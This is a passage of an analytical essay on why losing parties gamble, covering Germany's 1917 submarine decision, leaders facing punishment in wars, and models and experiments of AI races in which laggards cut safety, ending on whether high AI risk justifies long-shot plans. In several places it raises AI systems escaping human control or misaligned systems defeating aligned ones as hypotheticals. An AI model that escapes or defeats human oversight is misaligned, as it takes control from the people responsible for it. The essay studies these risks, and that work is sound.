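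The emperor and his advisers approved the campaign on 9 January, and it began on 1 February. German submarines soon sank several American ships. On 1 March, American newspapers published a telegram in which the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The United States declared war on 6 April. Submarines sank a great deal of shipping that spring, but Britain began protecting merchant ships in convoys and stayed in the war. In November 1918 the emperor lost his throne and Germany signed an armistice.

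It is fair to call the plan a gamble, because its supporters adopted it expecting to lose without it and knowing that it could make the defeat much worse. It is harder to show that they knowingly accepted a worse average result. Nobody seems to have estimated the odds of success, and anyone who believed the navy's forecast could have thought that the campaign improved Germany's prospects on average, which would have been an ordinary mistake about Britain.

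Some of the best evidence also comes from memoirs that Ludendorff, Bethmann Hollweg and the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister published after the defeat, when they had reason to portray the decision as forced. Hindenburg's summary is more reliable because it predates the outcome. The interior secretary, Karl Helfferich, also spoke before the outcome was known, warning in August 1916 that he could see "nothing but catastrophe" following the use of submarines at that time.

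Goemans and Fey argue that Germany was not mainly trying to signal its resolve. It had already launched submarine campaigns in February 1915 and March 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. They present the case as a demonstration of how the mechanism can work, not as a substitute for a test on many wars.

Waiting might have served Germany better than its leaders thought. Revolution broke out in Russia in March 1917, two months after their decision, and Russia left the war a year later. If the United States had stayed neutral, Germany could then have concentrated on a weaker set of enemies.

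### What happens to leaders who lose

A leader has a personal reason to settle if a moderate defeat is easier to survive than a disastrous one. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) compared the fates of leaders in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which fall between the two. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed after both moderate and disastrous defeats. They therefore had little to lose by fighting on, and wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

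According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, some researchers think the results of war affect the careers of democratic leaders most, while others think autocrats are more likely to be punished or rewarded for the outcome. The paper argues that earlier research neglected whether people hold the leader responsible for entering the war.

In *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) tested the effect of responsibility on 479 government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars from 1980 to 2010. She counted leaders as responsible if they were in charge when the war began, or if they had close political or family ties to the person who was. She made an exception for successors to strongmen who had made all the important decisions alone.

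In a typical war, the chance of the fighting ending in any given year was 14.3 percent when neither side had a responsible leader, 7.3 percent when one side did and 4.8 percent when both did. The next table gives her other main estimates, which hold factors such as military strength and casualties constant where relevant:

| Result | Leader not responsible for the war | Leader responsible for the war |
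|---|---|---|
| War ends in a major or total victory, or in total defeat | 19% | 68% |
| Leader makes concessions to end the war | 61% | 15% |
| Leader suffers punishment after doing badly | 38% | 79% |
| Leader suffers punishment after a stalemate | 25% | 51% |
| Leader suffers punishment after doing well | 15% | 22% |

Punishment here means losing power, exile, imprisonment, death or a major split in the leader's group, and Prorok counted it only when the war was a major cause. Responsibility made no statistically significant difference to whether leaders who did well were punished. It mattered when they did badly or failed to make progress, which is when a leader would be deciding whether to gamble.

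A summary of the later journal article, Prorok (2015), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, reports the same pattern with somewhat different figures. Responsible leaders were 69 percent less likely to make concessions, compared with 75 percent in the earlier work, and about four times as likely to end up with an extreme result.

Prorok found little sign that losing sides bring in new leaders in order to make peace. If they did, the new leaders' lack of responsibility for the war wouldn't be what made them settle. By her definition, 45 percent of leaders who took over during a war were responsible for it, compared with 42 percent of those who took over while it was going badly. Monthly data on African wars also showed no link between heavy recent losses and the arrival of a leader who wasn't responsible, but such leaders arrived only 18 times in the data, so a real link would have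 been easy to miss.

Conviction is harder to rule out. Leaders who start a war may care more about its aims than their successors do, and might refuse to compromise even if they faced no punishment. Prorok shows that leaders responsible for a war are in greater danger of being punished, but statistics like these can't show that they keep fighting because they fear it.

Her case study of Angola has the same difficulty. She argues that the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment helped wreck peace efforts in the 1980s and 1990s. His movement made peace within weeks of his death in battle in 2002, but by then it also had little prospect of winning.

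### Fear of punishment or dislike of losses

The leaders in Goemans and Fey's model have no taste for risk, and gamble only because of how they keep or lose office. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a rival explanation. According to this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they expect gains but seek it when they expect losses. For example, most people prefer an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. A leader who thinks this way might fight on even if her job were safe.

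As Goemans and Fey point out, prospect theory is hard to test on international conflicts because researchers struggle to identify the reference point in advance. At the end of 1916, German troops occupied most of Belgium and large areas of France and the Russian Empire. Germany was better off than in 1914 but short of the victory its leaders wanted. Prospect theory predicts a gamble only if those leaders measured their position against that victory.

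Prorok's results don't settle the matter either. A leader who started a war may compare the present with the situation before the war, while a successor may take the present as the starting point. The first leader would then see a loss where the successor didn't, and would take more risk even without fearing punishment.

A better test would look at cases where a leader's personal danger changed but the country's losses did not. Researchers could compare what losing leaders did before and after they received a credible offer of safe exile. The offer should make leaders more willing to settle if they were gambling to avoid punishment, but should have little effect if they were gambling only because they disliked national losses. Researchers could also study leaders whose countries were gaining, but not by enough to keep them in office. Fear of removal should make these leaders gamble, while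 prospect theory predicts caution if they measure gains from the country's position before the war.

Being behind doesn't make everyone seek risk. Hockey coaches whose teams were losing used to pull the goalkeeper too late. They faced extra blame if the gamble failed, whereas a leader who expects the same punishment for any defeat risks no extra punishment by gambling. This difference fits an explanation based on punishment, but it is weak evidence because coaches and heads of government differ in many other ways.

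### A safe way out for the loser

If leaders fight on because they fear what will happen to them, one remedy is to make losing less dangerous for them. Prorok recommends that negotiators address the personal security of leaders responsible for the war as well as the political issues. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) conclude from a formal model that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office has milder consequences. The model also correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic regimes get involved in wars.

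It matters whether the leader can still use the safe way out after fighting on. Let q be the chance that fighting on keeps the leader in power, and let r be the value to the leader of a safe retirement, on a scale where staying in power is worth 1 and punishment is worth 0. If only leaders who settle can retire safely, then:

value of settling = r

value of fighting on = q

The leader should settle if r is greater than q. But if a leader who fights on and loses can also retire safely, then:

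value of fighting on = q + (1 − q)r

A leader who fights on has a probability q of staying in power and values retirement at r, on a scale where staying in power is worth 1 and losing it without a retirement offer is worth 0. If the offer stays open, fighting on is worth q + (1 − q)r, which is always greater than r as long as the leader would rather stay in power than retire and has some chance of doing so. With q at 20 percent and r at 0.5, fighting on is worth 0.6 if the offer stays open and 0.2 if it lapses. A permanent offer can still help if the leader also cares about the country, because it halves the personal advantage of fighting on from 0.2 to 0.1. But an offer with a deadline gives even a completely selfish leader a reason to stop, because retiring is worth 0.5 and fighting on is worth only 0.2.

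The leader also has to believe the offer. After giving up power, he depends on successors and former enemies who may want to punish him and have little reason to keep their word once the war is over. In Goemans and Fey's model, citizens who promise to forgive a defeat also have little reason to keep that promise.

Even a credible offer has a moral drawback, because people responsible for many deaths may escape justice. It could also encourage future wars. In Downs and Rocke's account, the threat of punishment deters leaders from fighting recklessly, so a leader who expects a comfortable exile has less reason to avoid starting a war.

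Waiting for new leaders partly avoids this problem but can take decades. Prorok notes that peace talks between Colombia's government and the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after leaders who weren't responsible for the war came to power on both sides. The two sides reached an agreement in 2016, after more than 50 years of conflict. Colombian voters narrowly rejected the first version, and many of its opponents objected that guerrilla commanders who confessed to serious crimes could avoid prison.

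Giving up on prosecution may not always bring peace sooner. In Prorok's data, civil wars were more likely to end in a given year if the government had signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. This may be because governments that already wanted peace were more willing to sign.

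## Companies and states that are behind in AI

Owners of failing banks and leaders who are losing wars gamble mostly with other people's money and lives. A company or state that is behind in AI could be gambling with everyone's safety, including its own. This gives it a reason for caution that the bank owners don't have, but the reason isn't always strong enough to stop it from gambling.

### Deploying before it is safe

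*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a powerful new technology, such as a military application of AI. Each state's knowledge grows randomly, so the state that is behind may catch up. At every stage, each state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but the state understands it less well, so it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. By waiting, a state can learn to use a given version more safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

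The decision depends on enmity, which is how much a state minds losing to its rival. Suppose a state values winning at 0, losing at −E and a disaster at −1, where E is its enmity and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster is then worse than losing, even for bitter enemies.

A simplified version with a single decision shows how this works. Suppose a laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it deploys its best version now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise loses. Then:

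value of waiting = −E

value of deploying = −d − (1 − w − d)E

Deploying is better when:

E > d/(w + d)

If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the laggard's choice depends on how capable its version is:

| Chance that the laggard's version wins | Enmity above which the laggard deploys it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.20 |

A laggard that is far behind has so little chance of winning that it gives up, unless it thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster. A capable laggard deploys even if it thinks losing is only a quarter as bad as a disaster. In the full model too, a laggard cuts corners only if it is hostile enough and close enough to the leader.

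Suppose the capable laggard has an enmity of 0.5 and catches up. It understands the technology better, so it can have the same 40 percent chance of winning with only a 1 percent chance of disaster. It could also deploy a newer version with a 45 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, but the small gain isn't worth the extra danger. The shared risk therefore falls when this laggard catches up.

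The opposite happens if the laggard starts with only a 5 percent chance of winning. At the same level of enmity, it deploys nothing while it is that far behind, so it creates no risk. Drawing level raises the risk to 1 percent, but catching up just enough to have a 40 percent chance raises it to 10 percent. Helping a hostile laggard part of the way can therefore be worse than leaving it far behind or helping it draw level.

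Safety research can backfire for a similar reason. If researchers cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 3 percent, the laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning will deploy at any enmity above 0.375. At an enmity of 0.5, it would have held back when the chance of disaster was 10 percent but will now deploy, so the risk rises from zero to 3 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The effect matters when states are not yet using the most dangerous versions. If they would use them anyway, making those versions safer reduces the risk.

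The capable laggard's gamble lowers the two sides' combined expected result. At an enmity of 0.5, deploying improves the laggard's expected result by 0.15 but worsens the leader's by 0.30. Other countries also face a 10 percent chance of disaster and get no share of the prize.

Unlike the bank's owners, the laggard suffers if the gamble ends in disaster. But this deters it less as E approaches 1, because it then sees little difference between disaster and defeat. A government that expects a rival's victory to destroy it believes it has almost nothing to lose by gambling. Reducing that fear would make it more cautious, even if it remained just as far behind.

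One way to do this is to give the laggard a share of the benefits. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side is better off keeping it.

### What rivals know about each other

The laggard in these examples knows how far behind it is, but real states often have to guess. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how this affects the danger. In their model, each of two states chooses how much performance to give up for safety. If k₁ and k₂ are the performance levels that remain, then:

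chance that state 1 wins = 1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive the race is, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Suppose the states are equal in performance and one gives up enough safety to gain 0.1 units. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and more than 99 percent if m is 50. Giving up safety is therefore more tempting in a decisive race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races are usually more dangerous.

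Information about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of an AI race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win. The first effect is usually stronger, so the race is less risky when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that shared risk can fall when a laggard catches up, but catching up changes different things in the two models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up has learned to use the same technology more safely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose only once, with no option to wait and learn more, and sacrificing safety is more likely to decide the winner when the race is close. Whether narrowing a gap makes an AI race safer therefore depends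 partly on whether the laggard gains knowledge about safety as well as more powerful systems.

A leader may also take a laggard's risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this fear as one reason the United States pressed on, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

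In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the loser's AI systems could be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's, because each state has more reason to rely on the other's safety efforts.

States and companies also have to guess how a rival would respond if they slowed down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and examines why such a pause is hard to arrange.

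In one model, two equally advanced firms earn more by improving their technology, but further development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't start again, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither continues past the point where the danger outweighs the benefit of further progress.

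Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. They consider a technology so dangerous that two rational firms would both prefer to stop immediately. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the numbers they use for illustration, and an average delay of two years before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, there are three ranges:

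| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

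These levels of trust are low only because racing in the example is so dangerous that it leads to disaster after a year on average. If the danger, the benefit of progress and the harm from a rival's progress were all a tenth as large, the same formulas imply that both firms would race until disaster whenever trust was below about 33 percent.

Getting news of a rival's stop faster doesn't always make firms more likely to stop. Suppose each firm in the more dangerous example thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the two firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first and rely on its rival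 to follow.

The two firms in this model start out even, but the same problem could arise between a leader and a laggard. A laggard that thinks it has nothing to lose behaves much like a firm that never stops. A leader that suspects the laggard thinks this way has less reason to slow down, even if the laggard would have stopped.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models describe how rational players would act, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people actually do. Participants were recruited online and matched in pairs, and the analysis covered the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company competing with another to develop a technology.

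In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the other player did. The drawback was that a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

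chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even at 90 percent, a player in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe could win by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before running the experiment. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. But the rate of Unsafe choices was almost identical at 60 and 90 percent, and general willingness to take risks made no significant difference.

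The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. People in this group seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than those facing higher risks. A caption in the paper states the reverse, but this reading is consistent with the signs of the test statistics and the regression estimates.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their original predictions had failed. Such results are useful for generating ideas, but they are more likely to be chance patterns than results from analyses planned in advance.

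The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. When the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.3 times as high in the simpler regressions. The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. The next table uses the coefficients from the most detailed regression to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed when a participant was one step further behind:

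| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Participant chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Participant chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

Participants who were further behind were therefore more likely to choose Unsafe if they had just chosen Safe, but less likely if they had just chosen Unsafe. The first result in the table is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices. The two simpler regressions that include race position lean slightly the other way, with participants who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

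One difficulty is that choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so people inclined to choose it will often be ahead. This could hide a tendency for others to take more risk when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions don't isolate cause and effect, so the paper's title overstates the current evidence. A better test would randomly place people ahead or behind at the start of the race.

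The experiment also differs from an AI race in who bears the risk. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and only if that player won or tied. A player who was sure to lose could therefore choose Unsafe without danger, much as the owners of an insolvent bank can gamble without losing anything more. An AI disaster could harm the winner, the loser and people who weren't competing. The experiment leaves out harm to the loser, which is a laggard's main reason for caution, and harm to others, so it can't show how people would weigh them.

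The responses to an opponent's choices may be more relevant to AI. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy. If companies behave like this, one company that cuts corners could lead otherwise careful rivals to do the same.

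### How AI companies respond to rivals

Some AI companies have put this kind of response into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small in such a case.

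That argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's system, a second system may add little risk. But if each of two systems has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping human control, releasing the second adds almost as much risk as releasing the first, raising the total from 10 to 19 percent.

These clauses could apply to a leader as well as a laggard, since either may face a less careful rival. They are evidence that companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but a company can have such a clause without ever using it.

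Employees describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own later that year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The company also moved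 more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

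The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its other research.

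Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on more capable AI. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps doing this while AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its estimate isn't independent support for Lifland's.

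These estimates, including the AI Futures Project's, cover only how long the measures delay dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the next model will be. Even if those capabilities arrive only two days later than they otherwise would have, a company might fix an important security weakness in six weeks of safety work. It might also achieve very little in that time.

The delay fits the theory that the leading side should give up some of its lead to reduce the chance of a disaster. But Anthropic may have lost less by delaying than it seems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people have joined the company because of its responsible practices, and that rivals become more interested in those practices when they lose recruits over them. A public delay could therefore help Anthropic hire people and influence other companies, as well as make its models safer.

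One leader's delay is also weak evidence of what companies that are behind do. Anthropic had good reasons to publicise its caution, but a company that cut its safety tests to catch up would have good reason not to announce it. Public announcements therefore probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

Even if laggards do test less, they may not be gambling. They may have less money and fewer safety researchers, or think that weaker models need less testing. As with the weightlifters, comparing the same competitor in different positions would be more informative. Researchers could look at how much time and computing power a developer spent on safety tests before and after a rival unexpectedly pulled ahead, and compare any change with that at developers whose positions stayed the same.

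It is also unclear whether Chinese developers are close enough to the leaders to gain from deploying a system early. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a system several months behind could still win a decisive advantage, a hostile government might have reason to deploy it early. The government would have much less reason to take that risk if AI improves so quickly that such a system has almost no chance against the leader's.

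## Does a high risk of AI catastrophe justify long shots?

Trying almost any plan to prevent an AI catastrophe makes sense only if humanity's chances without the plan are very poor, and how poor they have to be depends on how much damage the plan could do. People who expect a catastrophe sometimes reason that humanity is going to lose anyway, so it should try long shots, as a coach might when the team is far behind.

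### A test for long-shot plans

Three probabilities are enough to compare trying a plan with not trying it:

- The baseline survival probability, p, is the chance that humanity comes through advanced AI safely if nobody tries the plan.
- The rescue chance, g, is the chance that the plan saves a world that was heading for catastrophe.
- The ruin chance, h, is the chance that the plan destroys a world that would otherwise have come through.

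Without the plan, humanity is heading for catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and the plan then saves it with probability g. With probability p, humanity is going to survive, and the plan then ruins it with probability h. So:

change in the chance of survival = (1 − p)g − ph

This is positive exactly when:

g/h > p/(1 − p)

The right side of the inequality is the odds of survival. If p is 20 percent, these odds are 1 to 4, so the plan helps only if its rescue chance is more than a quarter of its ruin chance.

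Suppose a plan has a rescue chance of 0.5 percent and a ruin chance of 5 percent. The next table shows its effect in percentage points:

| Chance of survival without the plan | Gain from rescue | Loss from ruin | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.25 | +0.23 |
| 9.1% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.50 | −2.25 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 4.50 | −4.45 |

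The same plan is slightly helpful if humanity has a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe without it, and harmful if that chance is 20 percent. It can raise the chance by at most half a percentage point but lower it by nearly five.

Someone who is unsure about p can use its average value, provided g and h stay the same, because the change in the chance of survival equals g − p(g + h). Suppose she is 80 percent sure that humanity's chance is 1 percent and gives the other 20 percent to a chance of 50 percent. Her average is 10.8 percent, so the plan lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. She should reject it even though she is 80 percent sure that it would help.

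The table probably overstates the benefit of the plan at the top, because it keeps the rescue chance fixed as p falls. If AI is so hard to control that humanity has only a 1 percent chance, a desperate plan is less likely to work too. If its rescue chance drops to 0.05 percent, the whole gain disappears. Even at p = 5 percent, the plan needs a rescue chance of at least 0.26 percent to break even, so an inventor who overestimates it by a factor of two will do net harm. Nobody can measure probabilities this small anywhere near that accurately.

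### Death with dignity

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and suggested that people should help humanity "die with dignity". He teased readers about whether he meant it, but Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing him say basically the same things on other days.

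Despite the name, Yudkowsky wasn't telling people to give up. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival:

log-odds = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A 50 percent chance of survival has log-odds of 0, a 4.7 percent chance has log-odds of −3, and a 95.3 percent chance has log-odds of +3. Yudkowsky measures log-odds in bits, where each extra bit doubles the odds, but this changes only the size of the unit.

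Log-odds make progress visible when the chances are tiny. Raising the chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.002 percent adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. The second improvement is still more valuable, because it saves humanity about one time in six, while the first does so about one time in 100,000. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when he thought humanity's chance was around 50 percent, where the same gain in log-odds raises the probability most.

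Yudkowsky expected some readers to draw a different lesson from his pessimism. They might say that if a clever scheme is the only hope, people should act as though it will work, since everyone dies otherwise. In the test, this sets p to zero, which makes the chance of ruin irrelevant. He gives several reasons against acting this way.

People rarely stop at a single convenient assumption. Each time they face another unpleasant fact, they can tell themselves that it would mean certain doom, so they may as well assume it is false. If someone makes five independent assumptions like this, each with a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 400, so a plan that relies on them is almost certainly designed for a world other than the real one.

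He also thinks that surprises in a new and difficult field are mostly bad. An engineer who misunderstands rockets usually gets an early explosion, not a rocket that flies perfectly on half the fuel. He concludes that a scheme that seems to have a 40 percent chance of working in such a field really has none. This is a rule of thumb, but there is good reason to expect some error in that direction, because someone who picks the most promising of many schemes will tend to pick one whose chances she has overestimated.

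These two points lower the rescue chance. Yudkowsky's other points concern the harm. Desperate schemes take people and money away from work that could help in the world as it is, and the people who invent them often dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. If humanity survives, he expects the reason to be that something unexpectedly went well and people who had kept working on the real problem were ready to use it. A scheme that takes those people away from that work, or damages their reputation for honesty, can destroy that chance of survival.

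### How much bad surprises matter

Log-odds also make it possible to check how much of this argument depends on surprises being bad. Suppose a plan will move humanity's log-odds either up by 2 or down by 2:

| Chance of survival without the plan | After a good surprise | After a bad surprise | Average if both are equally likely | How likely the good surprise must be for the plan to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
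| 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.7% | 13.8% | More than 15.5% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50% | More than 50% |
| 95.3% | 99.3% | 73.1% | 86.2% | More than 84.5% |

If humanity starts with a 4.7 percent chance of survival, an even gamble almost triples that chance on average, because there is far more room to rise than to fall. Yudkowsky's pessimism about the starting point strengthens this case for an underdog to take risks. But he also expects surprises to go badly, which defeats the case. If desperate plans go badly nine times out of ten, the average chance of survival falls to 3.3 percent, which is worse than not gambling.

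So someone can agree with Yudkowsky that the situation is dire and still want to gamble, if she thinks the chance of a good surprise is higher than about one in six. She would disagree with him only about how plans turn out.

People who want humanity to survive should compare plans by averaging the probability of survival across each plan's possible outcomes. Converting that average to log-odds keeps the plans in the same order, but averaging the log-odds of the separate outcomes can change the order. The even gamble, for example, almost triples the chance of survival but leaves the average log-odds at −3, where it started.

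### Playing to outs

Ladish accepts the goal of improving the log-odds but finds talk of dying demotivating. He prefers to talk about "outs", a term from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player's outs are the cards she could still draw, or her opponent could fail to draw, that would give her a chance to win. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card from the 40 left in her deck. She should play so that drawing this card would win her the game, even though she will probably lose, because she gains nothing by losing more narrowly.

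Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a healthier attitude. He would have people spend much of their time looking for outs, such as new approaches to alignment, unusually talented researchers or ways to slow an arms race, rather than bet on one unlikely scheme. He expects most crazy or violent plans to fail. He also thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan when the other parts may never come together. This differs from wishful thinking because the person doesn't assume the other parts will work.

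Readers objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, while people working on AI risk don't know all of humanity's outs and may be able to name only a small share of them. In the test, p includes the outs that nobody has noticed. Suppose someone sees one out with a 1 percent chance of saving humanity and believes there is no other hope, but humanity actually has a 5 percent chance of surviving through developments she hasn't thought of. If her plan would halve that chance, it lowers the overall chance of survival from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent, while she believes it raises it from 0 to 1 percent.

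Some readers also worried that many people playing to different outs would get in each other's way, and that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem. Ladish answered that the shortage of good plans was the larger problem, and that Yudkowsky's constant criticism had discouraged at least one leading researcher. Both could be true, because a slogan that helps a hundred people work harder may still do harm on balance if one capable person takes it as a reason to try something terrible.

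American football offers a bolder version of the argument. A team that is 30 points down with eight minutes left needs four touchdowns. Short, safe passes may cut the loss from 30 points to 14, but they won't win the game. To have a chance of winning, the team has to throw long passes that will probably fail. In an ordinary game, a coach also has to think about injuries and the rest of the season. A 2022 essay that used this example treated AI as a rare case where no later game matters and people should therefore do whatever gives them the best chance of winning.

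The football analogy gets the payoff roughly right, but a team that is 30 points down can see that it is losing, and we have no comparable way to tell whether humanity is. If humanity is in fact slightly more likely than not to avoid an AI catastrophe, a long shot that fails could cause one that would otherwise have been avoided.

### Whether luck and ordinary work could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that humanity could achieve "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if the field of AI safety barely grew and produced no surprising insights.

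In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, AI systems of roughly human ability turn out to be fairly easy to align, perhaps with methods researchers already know. Companies might use AI "watchdogs" to find flaws in other systems, test models by trying to make them misbehave, or train them partly on what is happening inside them. Large numbers of safe systems could then help with alignment research, detect dangerous systems and strengthen computer security. None of this has to go especially well, because he thinks most successful human projects look like a disaster up close.

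He considers three main objections: AI might quickly become too powerful for its supervisors, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50 percent likely. If each independently had a 40 percent chance of being true, and any one would be fatal, humanity would still have a 22 percent chance of surviving. At those odds, the plan in the first table would do more harm than good.

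His view also favors making many modest improvements in research, security, monitoring and public communication. If the outcome is still open, each of these can help, and most carry little risk of ruin. If survival instead depends on a miracle, people should mainly buy time or look for brilliant new ideas.

Evidence since 2023 has made this optimism harder to justify. Karnofsky noted that the most capable models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and he guessed that this would change for the worse. He also drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually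 and that people would make it safe. By September 2026, he saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

### How likely catastrophe is
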